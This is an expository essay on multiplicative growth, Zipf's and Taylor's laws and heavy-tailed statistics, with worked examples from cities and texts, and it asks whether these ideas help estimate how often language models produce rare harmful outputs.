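# Random multiplicative growth, Zipf-like heavy tails in language model outputs, and estimates of rare harmful outputs

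## Heavy tails, Zipf's law, Taylor's law and the question asked of language models

In random multiplicative growth, each step multiplies a quantity by a random factor. A city's population changes this way when it grows by 2% one year and shrinks by 1% the next, and so does money in the stock market. In *Zipf's and Taylor's laws*, James, Azaele and colleagues (2018) studied populations that grow like this while random changes in conditions affect all their members at once. The sizes of these populations come to follow Zipf's law, with a few enormous populations and many small ones, and their fluctuations follow Taylor's law, with a variance that rises as the square of the mean.

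Their paper studies population sizes, using data on US cities and counties, and does not discuss language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. But word counts in ordinary text also roughly follow Zipf's law, and the companies that run language models have a practical reason to care about rare events, because a harmful answer that occurs once in ten million replies will occur often if enough people ask. This raises the question of whether the same mechanism could account for heavy tails in what the models write and in how often they do harm.

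### Heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its largest values. Its key feature is how fast the probabilities shrink, which is usually compared with the exponential distribution, where each step of the same length cuts the probability by the same fraction. For example, if half the atoms in a radioactive sample survive one minute, a quarter survive two minutes and an eighth survive three.

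A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart define a distribution as heavy-tailed if the ratio of F̄(x) to e^(−μx) is unbounded as x grows, for every positive μ. Here F̄(x) is the probability that a quantity exceeds x. The Pareto distribution, for which F̄(x) falls as a power of x, meets this definition, but the normal distribution (the bell curve) and the exponential distribution do not.

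The difference is small near the middle of the distribution but very large far out in the tail. For example, under a Pareto distribution with F̄(x) = 1/x² above a minimum of 1, a value at least ten times the mean has a probability of 1 in 400. Under an exponential distribution with the same mean, the probability is about 1 in 22,000. For values at least a hundred times the mean, the probabilities are 1 in 40,000 under the Pareto and about 1 in 3 × 10^43 under the exponential. With a heavy tail, extreme values are likely enough that a few cases can make up much of the total.

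The lognormal distribution is the awkward case. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a normal distribution. If one multiplies many independent random factors together, the logarithm of the product is a sum of many independent terms, and such sums tend towards the bell curve. Multiplicative growth with nothing added therefore leads to a lognormal, and not to Zipf's law. A lognormal tail is heavier than any exponential but lighter than any power of x, and its mean and variance are finite. (Some authors reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions with infinite variance, which would exclude it.)

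Power laws and lognormals are hard to tell apart in data. On logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a parabola, but a short stretch of a parabola looks straight, as Newman points out in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. For a product of 100 factors, each of which typically varies by a factor of about 2.7, the bend is visible only if the data span more than four orders of magnitude, and many data sets span less.

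### Zipf's law in two forms

In the rank form of Zipf's law, the frequency of a word in a long text is proportional to 1/r^a, where r is the word's rank, counted from the most common word down, and a is close to 1. When a is exactly 1, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, and the tenth occurs a tenth as often. According to the *Zipf law* entry of the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, J. B. Estoup noticed this pattern in word counts before G. K. Zipf, who tried to explain it in a 1949 book.

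The density form instead gives the number of words with a given frequency n. That number is proportional to 1/n^(1 + 1/a), so a = 1 gives an inverse square. James and colleagues use the density form to define Zipf's law.

Newman explains how the two forms are related. A word's rank r is the number of words at least as frequent as it is, including itself. If the frequency at rank r is C/r^a, then the number of words with at least n occurrences is (C/n)^(1/a). The density is the rate at which this count falls as n rises, and differentiating raises the exponent by one, from 1/a to 1 + 1/a.

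An idealised text illustrates the agreement. If a is 1 and the most common word occurs 100,000 times, the word at rank r occurs 100,000/r times.

| Occurrences (from, up to but not including) | Ranks | Distinct words | Width of the range | Words per unit of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2–10 | 9 | 90,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 11–100 | 90 | 9,000 | 0.01 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 101–1,000 | 900 | 900 | 1 |
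| 10 to 100 | 1,001–10,000 | 9,000 | 90 | 100 |

The ranks come from the rank form. In the last column, a tenfold rise in the number of occurrences divides the density by 100, because the density is proportional to the inverse square of the number of occurrences.

Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2019) show in *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* that, for whole-number counts, the match between the rank and density forms is exact only for large n. They also simulated data from both forms with known exponents and tried to recover those exponents. They succeeded by fitting the density form, though sometimes with a bias, but found the rank form unsuitable for fitting.

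Real data are Zipf-like, meaning they follow Zipf's law only approximately. The strict law with a = 1 implies that a word's rank times its frequency is about equal to the number of distinct words. James Joyce's *Ulysses* has 29,899 distinct words among 260,430 running words, so "the", the most common word, should occur about 30,000 times, but it occurs 14,934 times. The strict law also implies that half of all distinct words occur once and ten in eleven occur no more than ten times, so most distinct words are rare even in a very long text.

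A small difference in the exponent can determine whether a power law has a finite mean. The mean is infinite when the density exponent is 2 or less. Any finite sample still has an average, but occasional huge values keep changing it, so it is a poor predictor of the next sample's average. Newman estimates the exponent at 2.20 for word frequencies in *Moby Dick*, just above that threshold, and at 1.94 for the frequencies of US family names, just below it.

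### Independent events, shared conditions and Taylor's law

Unlike Zipf's law, which describes how sizes compare with one another, Taylor's law describes how much they fluctuate. It states that the variance is proportional to the mean raised to a power b (Xu, 2015, *Taylor's power law*). The British ecologist Lionel Roy Taylor published it in 1961, after comparing the mean and variance of population density in 24 data sets.

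The value of b depends a good deal on whether the parts of a total vary independently. Two events are independent when learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Eisler, Bartos and Kertész (2007), in *Fluctuation scaling in complex systems*, illustrate the two extremes with coins. The sum of 100 fair coins marked 0 and 1 has a mean of 50 and a variance of 25. Doubling the number of coins doubles both, so b = 1. If the coins always landed the same way up, they would act like a single coin marked 0 and 100, which also has a mean of 50 but a variance of 2,500. Doubling the 100 to 200 doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so b = 2.

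A Taylor exponent of 1 can mean complete independence, if it is calculated from the variance, or complete synchrony, if it is calculated from the standard deviation. Eisler and colleagues plot the standard deviation against the mean, so their exponent α is b/2 and runs from 1/2 for independent parts to 1 for synchronised ones. James and colleagues write the variance as the mean to the power 2α, which is equivalent. Research on text uses both conventions. *Taylor's law for Human Linguistic Sequences* (2018) uses the standard deviation and reports an exponent of about 0.58 for over 1,100 texts in 14 languages, which is b ≈ 1.16. *A Comparison of Two Fluctuation Analyses for Natural Language Clustering Phenomena* (2020) uses the variance but also calls the exponent α.

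If events occur independently at a constant rate, the number that occur in a given window of time follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. The variance of this count equals its mean, and statisticians call any variance beyond that overdispersion.

Shared conditions are a common cause of overdispersion, and the law of total variance gives the size of their effect. The variance of a count equals the average variance within each set of conditions plus the variance of the means across conditions. Suppose a service averages 5 errors on good days and 15 on bad days, half of all days are bad, and the number of errors on each kind of day follows a Poisson distribution. The variance is 5 on good days and 15 on bad days, which averages 10. The two means each lie 5 away from the overall mean of 10, so the variance between them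 is 25. The total variance is 35, compared with 10 for a Poisson count with the same mean.

In this example, the errors are independent if we know what kind of day it is. If we don't know, a run of errors in the morning is evidence of a bad day, and so of more errors by evening. The same happens whenever we don't observe a shared shock, which is a single change that moves the probability of an event for many cases together.

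When events are very rare, a Taylor's law exponent of b = 1 is no evidence that they are independent. Eisler and colleagues counted the e-mails people sent in windows of about a second. Almost nobody sends two different e-mails in one second, so nearly every count was 0 or 1. If p is the probability of a 1, such a count has mean p and variance p − p², which is practically p when p is small. The variance is then proportional to the mean, so b = 1 whatever drives the behaviour.

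### Two meanings of "stationary"

A process has a stationary distribution if the sizes it produces reach a distribution and then keep it. For example, individual cities may grow and shrink for centuries while the proportions of large and small cities stay the same. People also call a rate stationary when it does not change over time, but "constant rate" avoids confusing the two.

A random growth rate and the lack of a stationary distribution can each occur without the other. In the model of James and colleagues, the growth rate changes at random at every step, yet the sizes have a stationary distribution. A population with a constant positive growth rate grows exponentially and never has a stationary distribution.

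When estimating risk, it matters whether a rate varies around a stable pattern or drifts without ever settling. In the example of good and bad days, the pattern is stable, so a year of records is a fair sample of next year, even though nobody can predict whether tomorrow will be good or bad. If the rate drifts, the records may describe conditions that no longer exist.

### Why rare outputs reach users

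A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, so the same prompt can get a different reply each time. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw, and a temperature of 1.0 leaves them unchanged. No token has a probability of exactly zero unless the operator cuts off unlikely tokens.

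*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. This can be very small without being zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), models that would appear safe in a short test produced a harmful output for some prompts only after 10,000 or more samples.

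Suppose a behaviour occurs in one reply in ten million. A test with a million replies would miss it about nine times in ten. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). One request from each would produce about 100 instances. If the requests were independent and the rate constant, the count would be Poisson and would nearly always fall between 70 and 130. With shared shocks, the expected count could still be 100, but the count on a given day might be far from it.

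### The argument in four premises

Someone who wanted to carry the mechanism over from cities to language models would have to argue roughly as follows.

1. Multiplicative growth under environmental variability (random change in the conditions that set the rate for all members of a group at once) yields Zipf's law, and Taylor's law with b = 2.
2. The outputs of language models have such tails.
3. Something in language models, or in the way people train and use them, grows in this multiplicative way.
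4. Counts of harmful outputs inherit the pattern.

James and colleagues use simulations and an approximate derivation to support the first premise for populations that meet certain conditions. The second premise has to be checked by careful measurement. Nair and colleagues describe how researchers in one field after another have discovered a heavy tail, found more of them with intuitive but flawed methods, declared them universal, and later had to withdraw some of the claims. The withdrawn claims include ones about the power grid and the internet graph.

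The third and fourth premises are conjectures, and nothing in the founding paper supports them. The third does not follow from the first two, because processes other than this kind of growth could also produce Zipf's law. Sources disagree about how much one can infer from Zipf's law about the process that produced it. *Models of Universal Power-Law Distributions* concludes that the essence of Zipf's law is a change in size proportional to size, which would make the third premise easier to defend. Newman reports the more common view that many mechanisms produce power laws and that different ones apply in different cases. Eisler and colleagues are similarly cautious about Taylor's law. They hold that no value of the exponent can identify the process behind it, though a measured value can rule some processes out. Newman and Eisler and colleagues have the stronger case, because a single alternative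 mechanism is enough to invalidate the inference, and there are several.

Another difficulty with the fourth premise is that harmful replies do not obviously produce more harmful replies in the way that a city's inhabitants have children. However, one part of the premise does not require growth. If a new model version, or a newly popular trick for getting round a model's safeguards, changes the probability of harm in millions of conversations at once, the law of total variance applies to the count of harmful outputs just as it does to errors on good and bad days.

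## Why shared fluctuations make variance grow with the square of size

The arithmetic of good and bad days also applies to a population whose members reproduce. James and colleagues start from the Galton-Watson process, a model in which each individual leaves a random number of successors at every step. An individual with no successors has died, one with a single successor has merely survived, and one with three has survived and had two children. If a population has n members now, its size at the next step is

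x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

where xᵢ is the number of successors of individual i.

### Independent individuals

The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. If the n individuals are independent and each one's number of successors has variance v, the size of the next population has variance nv. The change in size has the same variance, because subtracting the known current size n shifts every outcome equally. James and colleagues assume that each individual's number of successors follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, so v = λ and the variance of the change is nλ.

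This is Taylor's law with b = 1. If λ is 1, a town of 100 people typically changes by about 10 people per step, or 10% of its size. A city of a million changes by about 1,000, or 0.1%, because individual luck averages out more in a large population.

### A rate that the whole group shares

Some influences, such as a housing boom or the closure of a large employer, reach everyone in a city at once. To represent them, James and colleagues draw a new random λ at each step and apply it to all members of the group. The individuals are still independent given λ.

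The law of total variance then splits the variance of the change into two parts:

- For a given λ, the variance is nλ. The average of this over all values of λ is n E[λ], where E[λ] is the mean of λ.
- For a given λ, the expected size of the next population is nλ. The variance of this across values of λ is n² Var(λ), because multiplying a quantity by n multiplies its variance by n².

Adding them gives

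Var(change) = n E[λ] + n² Var(λ).

For example, if the shared rate has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.0001, it typically moves by 1% from one step to the next.

| Population n | n E[λ] | n² Var(λ) | Standard deviation as a share of n | The same share with constant λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 10.05% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.41% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1.005% | 0.1% |

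The shared rate hardly changes how much the town of 100 fluctuates. But the city of a million fluctuates ten times as much as it would with a constant rate, and no city, however large, would fluctuate by less than 1%, because adding people does not average out a rate they all share.

The n and n² terms are equal at the crossover size, n_c = E[λ]/Var(λ), which is 10,000 in this example. As n increases, b rises gradually from close to 1 well below the crossover to close to 2 well above it. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the variance against n is 1 + n/(n + n_c), which is 1.09 at a tenth of the crossover size, 1.5 at the crossover and 1.91 at ten times the crossover. Someone whose data cover only this range could fit a straight line and report an exponent such as 1.4 or 1.6, even though the variance does not follow a single power law.

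The formula for n_c depends on the Poisson assumption. In general, the numerator is the variance in one individual's number of successors at fixed λ, averaged over λ. If this variance is larger than it would be under a Poisson distribution, the crossover comes at a larger size.

### Correlated individuals

James and colleagues also obtain the n² term with a constant λ, by giving every pair of individuals a small correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, each with covariance ρλ, so

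Var(change) = nλ + n(n − 1)ρλ = nλ(1 − ρ) + n²ρλ

and the crossover size is n_c = 1/ρ − 1.

A correlation of one in ten thousand therefore puts the crossover at about 10,000 individuals. A correlation that small would be almost impossible to detect by watching two people, since estimating it takes on the order of a hundred million observations. But a population of 10,000 contains about 100 million ordered pairs. If each pair contributes a ten-thousandth of one individual's variance, the pairs together contribute as much as the 10,000 individual variances. In a population of a million, the pairs contribute a hundred times as much as the individuals.

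When individuals share a random rate λ, their numbers of successors have a correlation of Var(λ)/(E[λ] + Var(λ)). Substituting this for ρ in 1/ρ − 1 gives E[λ]/Var(λ), the crossover size from the shared-rate model. A shared rate is therefore one way for individuals to become correlated, but we cannot tell from the relation between mean and variance whether it is the actual cause.

Small, frequent shared movements can produce the same variance as large, rare ones. In their main simulation of correlated individuals, James and colleagues add the same random number z to everyone's number of successors, where z follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1/10,000. At nearly every step z is 0 and the individuals are independent. About once in 10,000 steps z is 1, everyone gains an extra successor, and the population roughly doubles. This has the same crossover size as a rate that moves by 1% at every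 step. However, about nine in ten records of 1,000 steps would contain no doubling, and calculating b from one of those records would give 1. For counts of harmful incidents as well as for cities, an exponent of 1 over a quiet period is therefore weak evidence against rare shared shocks.

### US cities and counties

James and colleagues found that, as predicted, the variance of population change in US data is proportional to n in small cities and counties and to n² in large ones, with a crossover near 10,000 inhabitants. In the shared-rate model, this crossover implies that the variance of the growth rate is about 1/10,000 of its mean. In the model with correlated individuals, it implies a correlation of about 1/10,000.

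They also simulated the shared-rate model, drawing λ from a gamma distribution, which covers positive quantities. If its scale is ν, the crossover size is 1/ν. They set the scale to 1/10,000 and the shape to 10,000, which gives λ a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1%. The simulated variance followed the formula, changing from growth proportional to n to growth proportional to n² at a size of about 10,000. Because they chose these values to match the cities, the simulation supports the derivation but is not independent evidence that cities work this way.

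Lasting differences in growth rate between cities could also explain the bend. A city has only one size at a time, so measuring the variance at a given size requires combining data from different cities of about that size. If each city had a constant growth rate but some grew faster than others, those differences would add an n² term to the variance, even though no city's conditions ever changed. Following individual cities over time would separate the two explanations, because a city with a constant rate would vary around its own trend with a variance proportional to n.

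### Vocabulary size in collections of texts

Lasting differences between groups are the main explanation for one form of Taylor's law in text. Gerlach and Altmann (2014), in *Scaling laws and fluctuations in the statistics of word frequencies*, counted the distinct words in texts of equal length and compared the mean and standard deviation of the counts. They used 3.7 million articles from the English Wikipedia, 76,723 articles from the journal PLOS ONE, and Google's counts of words in books published between 1520 and 2008, treating each year's books as one text.

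If words occurred independently and each had the same frequency in every text, the variance of vocabulary size could not exceed its mean. Texts averaging 2,500 distinct words would then have a standard deviation of at most 50 words. In all three collections, the standard deviation was about a tenth of the mean, or 250 words in this example. The variance therefore grows with the square of the mean (b = 2), and longer texts do not reduce the relative variation. For two texts of the same length, Gerlach and Altmann calculate that vocabularies must differ by about 28% before the difference is statistically significant.

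Writers tend to use a word several times in quick succession, and this clustering could have caused the extra variance. To check, Gerlach and Altmann shuffled the words within each PLOS ONE article, which breaks up the clusters but keeps the same words, and again counted the distinct words up to a given length. The relation between the mean and the standard deviation did not visibly change, so the extra variance comes from differences between articles and not from the order of words within them.

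Gerlach and Altmann attribute these differences mainly to topic. The word "network" makes up about 0.03% of all words in the PLOS ONE articles, but its frequency varies more than tenfold from article to article. An article about networks also uses other words from that subject and omits words from other subjects, so the presence of one word is evidence about many others. Gerlach and Altmann calculated the variance from the word frequencies in each article and got b = 2. A statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 100 topics gave the same result. In both calculations the extra variance came from covariances between pairs of words, as it does from pairs of individuals in a correlated population.

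They next joined randomly chosen articles into longer texts. As the number of articles in each text rose, b fell from about 2 to about 1, because each article brought its own topic and the topics averaged out. Variance grows with the square of size only if the members of a larger group still share the same conditions. A million chatbot replies to unrelated requests would resemble the joined articles, unless something common to all of them, such as the model version, also varied.

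Mazzolini, Agasso and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative routes to universal diversity scaling in component systems*, also found b close to 2 for the number of distinct words in 3,034 books and 50,000 Wikipedia articles, distinct bricks in 7,137 LEGO sets, and distinct families of protein parts in 8,337 bacterial genomes. They explain it with the law of total variance. If the ratio between topics' average vocabularies is the same at every text length, the variance between topics is proportional to the square of the overall mean, and it makes up most of the total variance once the vocabulary is large enough.

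They also examined a rival explanation, in which each new word makes further new words more likely. In the family of growth models they studied, this yields b = 2 only if the probability that the next word is new is proportional to the number of distinct words so far divided by the length so far. Books and Wikipedia articles show this pattern, but differences between topics produce it too, since a text that has used many distinct words in its first 5,000 probably has a topic or style that will keep adding new ones. The topic explanation needs fewer assumptions, because almost any lasting difference between texts is enough. For LEGO sets and genomes, however, differences between themes or bacterial classes don't fully explain the result. When Mazzolini and colleagues compared only sets with the same theme, or only bacteria from the same class, b stayed near 2. Either finer differences remain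 within those groups, or new components make others more likely.

### Word counts within texts, and in text from language models

*Taylor's law for Human Linguistic Sequences* applies Taylor's law to word counts. The method divides a text into segments of 5,620 words and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each word's count per segment. Each word becomes one point on a graph, and the exponent is the slope of the line through all the points. The value for written texts, b ≈ 1.16, indicates that words cluster only moderately. In *Moby Dick*, the frequent words with the largest fluctuations include "whale", "captain" and "sailor", while "to", "that" and "with" are among the steadiest.

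The exponent b depends strongly on word order. Shuffling all of *Moby Dick* spreads words like "whale" evenly through the book and lowers b to 1. The exponent also depends on segment length. It is close to 1 for very short segments and rises as they get longer, so exponents are hard to compare unless the researchers used the same segment length. The value of 1.16 also need not reflect a distinct process. Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico (2026), in *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling*, argue that each word has its own crossover size, and that pooling words on both sides of their crossovers produces exponents between 1 and 2.

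The first tests on text from neural networks date from 2018. *Taylor's law for Human Linguistic Sequences* reported b = 1, the same value as for shuffled text, for a network trained on Shakespeare's works one character at a time. That network used long short-term memory, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018), in *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties*, then tested six networks that predicted whole words and had each generate a million words. When trained on Wikipedia articles, the networks produced text with b between 1.04 and 1.18, compared with 1.24 for the articles. When trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, they produced text with b between 1.02 and 1.10, compared with 1.12 for the newspaper. The networks reproduced only some of the clustering in their training text.

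A later paper, *LLM-Generated Natural Language Meets Scaling Laws* (Wang, Xu and Ren, 2024), combined essays by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and found slightly more clustering in them than in human essays on the same prompts. Each collection had only about 50,000 words, and because the essays were combined, the exponent partly reflects differences between the prompts.

The table gives all these results as variance exponents, which are twice the published values.

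| Text | b | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *Moby Dick* with its words shuffled | 1.00 | *Taylor's law for Human Linguistic Sequences* |
| Written texts in 14 languages | about 1.16 | *Taylor's law for Human Linguistic Sequences* |
| Computer programs and music | about 1.58 | *Taylor's law for Human Linguistic Sequences* |
| Character-level network, 2018 | 1.00 | *Taylor's law for Human Linguistic Sequences* |
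| Word-level networks, 2018 | 1.02–1.18 | Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii |
| GPT-3.5 essays | 1.36 | Wang and colleagues |
| Human essays on the same prompts | 1.27 | Wang and colleagues |

Nobody appears to have published a Taylor exponent for the leading models of 2026, and there is little evidence from 2025. *Scale-free Characteristics of Multilingual Legal Texts and the Limitations of LLMs* (Chen and Tanaka-Ishii, 2025) compared text by OpenAI's GPT models with legal and general writing, and found it statistically closer to general writing. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) covers models up to GPT-5 and finds their text more homogeneous than human text, but it measures repeated sequences, which do not yield a Taylor exponent.

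Mazzolini and colleagues gave prompts of randomly chosen words to GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, two older and fairly small models. Among prompts of the same length, the number of distinct words in the reply increased roughly linearly with the number in the prompt. A prompt can therefore act as a shared condition for the whole reply. They did not measure how vocabulary variance grows in the models' text, so it is an open question whether b = 2 there, as in human writing.

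### Taylor's law without Zipf's law, and the reverse

James and colleagues suggest that Zipf's law appears when b = 2 but not when b = 1. This matches their simulations of populations that grow over many steps, but it does not hold in general.

Gamma-distributed rates can give b = 2 without any power law of sizes. Suppose that several online services each draw a new error rate every day from a gamma distribution, and that each day's number of errors is Poisson-distributed with that day's rate. If a service averages m errors a day and the gamma distribution has shape κ, the variance is m + m²/κ. Across services with the same κ and large enough means, b is close to 2. Yet the tail of each service's daily count falls exponentially. With κ = 1 and an average of 100 errors, the probability of at least 1,000 errors in a day is about 1 in 21,000, and the probability of at least 2,000 is about 1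 in 440 million. Under Zipf's law, doubling the threshold would only halve the probability.

The simulated cities also have gamma-distributed rates, but each step multiplies the population left by earlier steps. The services start from zero every day, so large values cannot compound. The exponent b = 2 describes the fluctuations in a single step, whereas Zipf's law in the model of James and colleagues comes from growth accumulated over many steps.

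Conversely, words can follow Zipf's law while b stays at 1. If words are drawn independently with fixed frequencies that follow Zipf's law, a word with frequency p has a mean count of Mp and a variance of Mp(1 − p) in a segment of M words. The variance is close to the mean even for the most common words. "The" makes up 5.7% of *Ulysses*, so in such a text its variance would be 94% of its mean, and for rarer words the two would be almost equal. The shuffled *Moby Dick* is a real example, since it has the same word frequencies as the novel.

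Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii tested the Simon process, which builds a text by either adding a new word or repeating a word chosen at random from the text so far. Common words are more likely to be repeated, so each word's count grows in proportion to its current frequency, much as a city's population does in multiplicative growth. The resulting text follows Zipf's law, but b is still 1 because no shared condition makes a word's count rise or fall across a whole segment.

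## How random multiplicative growth settles into Zipf's law

When the members of a large population share a random rate λ, individual luck nearly averages out, and each step multiplies the population by a factor A close to that step's λ. A has mean 1 + μ, where μ is the mean growth per step, and variance s², the variance of the shared rate. Whether many such multiplications lead to Zipf's law depends on μ, s², and what happens to populations that become very small.

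### Multiplication alone never settles

After t steps, a population's size n_t is its starting size multiplied by t random factors, so its distribution tends towards a lognormal. If the factors are independent and vary only a little, each adds about s² to the variance of ln n_t. The variance is then about s²t, which keeps growing, so the sizes never reach a stationary distribution. With s = 0.1, one standard deviation of ln n_t corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in size after 100 steps and 22,000 after 10,000 steps.

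The typical population also grows more slowly than the average. A town that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next ends with 75% of its original population, although its two growth rates average zero. For small fluctuations, the mean of ln A is about μ − s²/2. With μ = 0 and s = 0.1, the median population falls to 0.7% of its initial size after 1,000 steps, while a few very large populations keep the average constant.

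Sornette and Cont point out in *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero* that a very wide lognormal resembles a 1/n power law, not the 1/n² of Zipf's law. When s²t reaches 100, the density falls roughly as n^(−1.07) at a thousand times the median size and as n^(−1.14) at a million times the median.

### A floor under the sizes

Now suppose no population can fall below some minimum size. Gabaix's *Zipf's Law for Cities* (1999) gives a simple example in which every city either doubles, with probability 1/3, or halves, with probability 2/3, at each step. The average size stays constant, because 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

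Suppose 600 cities have 10,000 inhabitants, 300 have 20,000 and 150 have 40,000. The number of cities halves each time the size doubles, which is Zipf's law. In the next step, 200 of the smallest cities double and 100 of the largest halve, so 300 cities arrive at 20,000. They replace the 300 cities that leave that size, so the number there stays the same.

A pattern with the same number of cities at every size would also reproduce itself. With 300 cities at each size, 100 would arrive from below and 200 from above, which keeps the count at 300. But twice as many cities would move down as up between neighboring sizes, so the pattern would need an endless supply of giant cities from outside. The Zipf pattern needs no outside supply, because 200 cities move up from 10,000 to 20,000 and 200 move down. At the floor, cities that would have halved stay where they are.

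The same balance gives the general result. Let p(n) be the density of population sizes, and let the flux J(n) be the net rate at which populations pass upwards through size n. If the steps are small,

J = μnp − ½ d(s²n²p)/dn.

The first term is the movement due to mean growth. The second is the net movement due to random fluctuations, whose variance is s²n² for a population of size n. In a stationary distribution, as many populations arrive at each size as leave it, so J is the same at every size. No population crosses the floor, so J is zero there and everywhere else.

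Writing q for s²n²p, zero flux means

dq/dn = (2μ/s²) × q/n.

The solution is q ∝ n^(2μ/s²), and dividing by s²n² gives

p(n) ∝ n^(−2 + 2μ/s²).

When μ is zero, this density falls as n^(−2), as in Zipf's law. The exponent 2 comes directly from Taylor's law. If the variance of a step were proportional to n^b and mean growth were zero, n^b × p would have to be constant, so the density p would fall as n^(−b).

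James and colleagues give the exponent as −2 + μ/σ², without the factor of 2 in the second term. They define their noise so that it contributes a variance of 2σ² per unit of time, and substituting s² = 2σ² makes the two formulas agree. However, they also equate σ² with the variance of the growth rate. Putting that variance into their formula gives a departure from −2 half as large as it should be.

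### Below the crossover size

The derivation so far ignores individual luck. With the full variance from the previous section, nE[λ] + s²n², and zero mean growth, the same steps give

p(n) ∝ 1/[n(n + n_c)],

where n_c is the crossover size. Well below n_c the density falls as 1/n, and well above it as 1/n². At ten times the crossover size the local exponent is still only −1.91. With a floor of one person and a crossover at 10,000, about one population in 13 is above the crossover, so the model predicts Zipf's law for only a minority of groups.

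If the rate is constant and all randomness is individual, the density never bends towards 1/n². The variance is then nE[λ], and zero flux gives

p(n) ∝ (1/n) × e^(2μn/E[λ]).

When μ is negative, the exponential cuts off the large sizes. With μ = −0.001 and Poisson-distributed numbers of successors, the density follows 1/n up to a few hundred people and then falls exponentially. When μ is zero the cutoff disappears, but the total probability under 1/n is infinite, so there is no stationary distribution. James and colleagues report an exponent of −1 for constant rates with zero or negative mean growth, but this is correct only below the cutoff.

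### The Kesten condition

The diffusion equation is an approximation for small steps. The mathematician Harry Kesten proved an exact result in 1973 for populations that change according to

n_(t+1) = An_t + B,

where B is a positive random inflow that keeps the population away from zero. To see where the exponent comes from, let G(x) be the share of populations larger than x. At large sizes B hardly matters, so a population will exceed x at the next step if it now exceeds x/A. A stationary distribution must therefore satisfy G(x) = E[G(x/A)]. If G(x) is proportional to x^(−k), this equation becomes

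E[A^k] = 1.

The positive solution k is the tail exponent, and the density falls as n^(−1−k). Gabaix (2009), in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, calls the condition Champernowne's equation, after the economist who derived it in his 1937 doctoral dissertation. According to Sornette's *Multiplicative processes and power laws*, the result also requires that the mean of ln A be negative, that A sometimes be greater than 1, and that something push small values away from zero.

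If E[A] = 1, then k = 1 is a solution whatever the distribution of A. This is the exact version of the result for zero mean growth. For other values of μ, the diffusion approximation gives k = 1 − 2μ/s². The table shows a few cases.

| Mean growth μ | Standard deviation s | Tail exponent k | Effect of doubling the size threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | halves the number of populations above it |
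| −0.01 | 0.3 | 1.22 | divides it by 2.3 |
| −0.02 | 0.289 | 1.48 | divides it by 2.8 |
| −0.001 | 0.01 | 21 | divides it by about 2 million |

Sornette and Cont simulated the third case, with A spread evenly between 0.48 and 1.48. The exact condition gives k ≈ 1.47, which is almost the same as the approximate value and agrees with their simulation. The approximation is also good in the other two cases with negative growth, where the exact values are 1.23 and 21.0 if A is lognormal.

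The last row is technically a power law, but it is far from Zipf's law. Very large populations are so rare that no realistic sample would show a noticeable heavy tail.

### Mean growth must be small compared with the variance

The two cases with k = 1.22 and k = 21 show that a small μ is not enough to produce Zipf's law. Mean growth is ten times closer to zero in the second case, but its variance is 900 times smaller. Zipf's law requires |μ| to be much smaller than s². James and colleagues state this condition correctly in their derivation, but in their closing summary they reverse it and say that Zipf's law emerges when the mean growth rate is much larger than the variance.

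A stationary distribution exists even when mean growth μ is slightly positive, as long as μ is less than s²/2, because the mean of ln A is then negative and typical populations still drift down towards the floor. With positive mean growth, the tail exponent k is below 1, which makes the mean size infinite. More generally, as *The transition from homeostasis to stochasticity induced catastrophe* (2024) explains, the average of the p-th power of size is finite only for p below k, so the variance is finite only if k is greater than 2.

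### Small populations need a floor, an inflow or replacements

A strict minimum size is difficult to justify for cities, which can shrink to nothing. James and colleagues use a minimum of one person, which they interpret as a simple way to represent immigration. They also tried a constant inflow of people and different minimum sizes, and neither changed their results.

Migration between cities can play the same role. *Stochastic equations and cities* (Barthelemy, 2023) describes a model that Bouchaud and Mézard developed for wealth. Applied to cities, the model assumes that a share I of each city's people leaves per unit of time and spreads evenly over all cities. Arrivals add little to a city far above the average size, so emigration affects a large city in the same way as a mean growth rate of −I. In the notation used here, the tail exponent is k = 1 + 2I/s². If s² is 0.01 per year, k is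 1.2 when 0.1% of people move each year and 3 when 1% do. Migration keeps small cities from vanishing, but k stays close to the Zipf value of 1 only if I is small compared with s².

Zipf's law can also arise without a floor on size if new groups keep appearing. In *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth*, Malevergne, Saichev and Sornette (2010) model firms that enter the market at random times, grow multiplicatively, and leave when they become too small or suddenly go bankrupt. Firm sizes follow Zipf's law only if existing firms, after allowing for bankruptcies, grow at the same rate as total investment in new firms.

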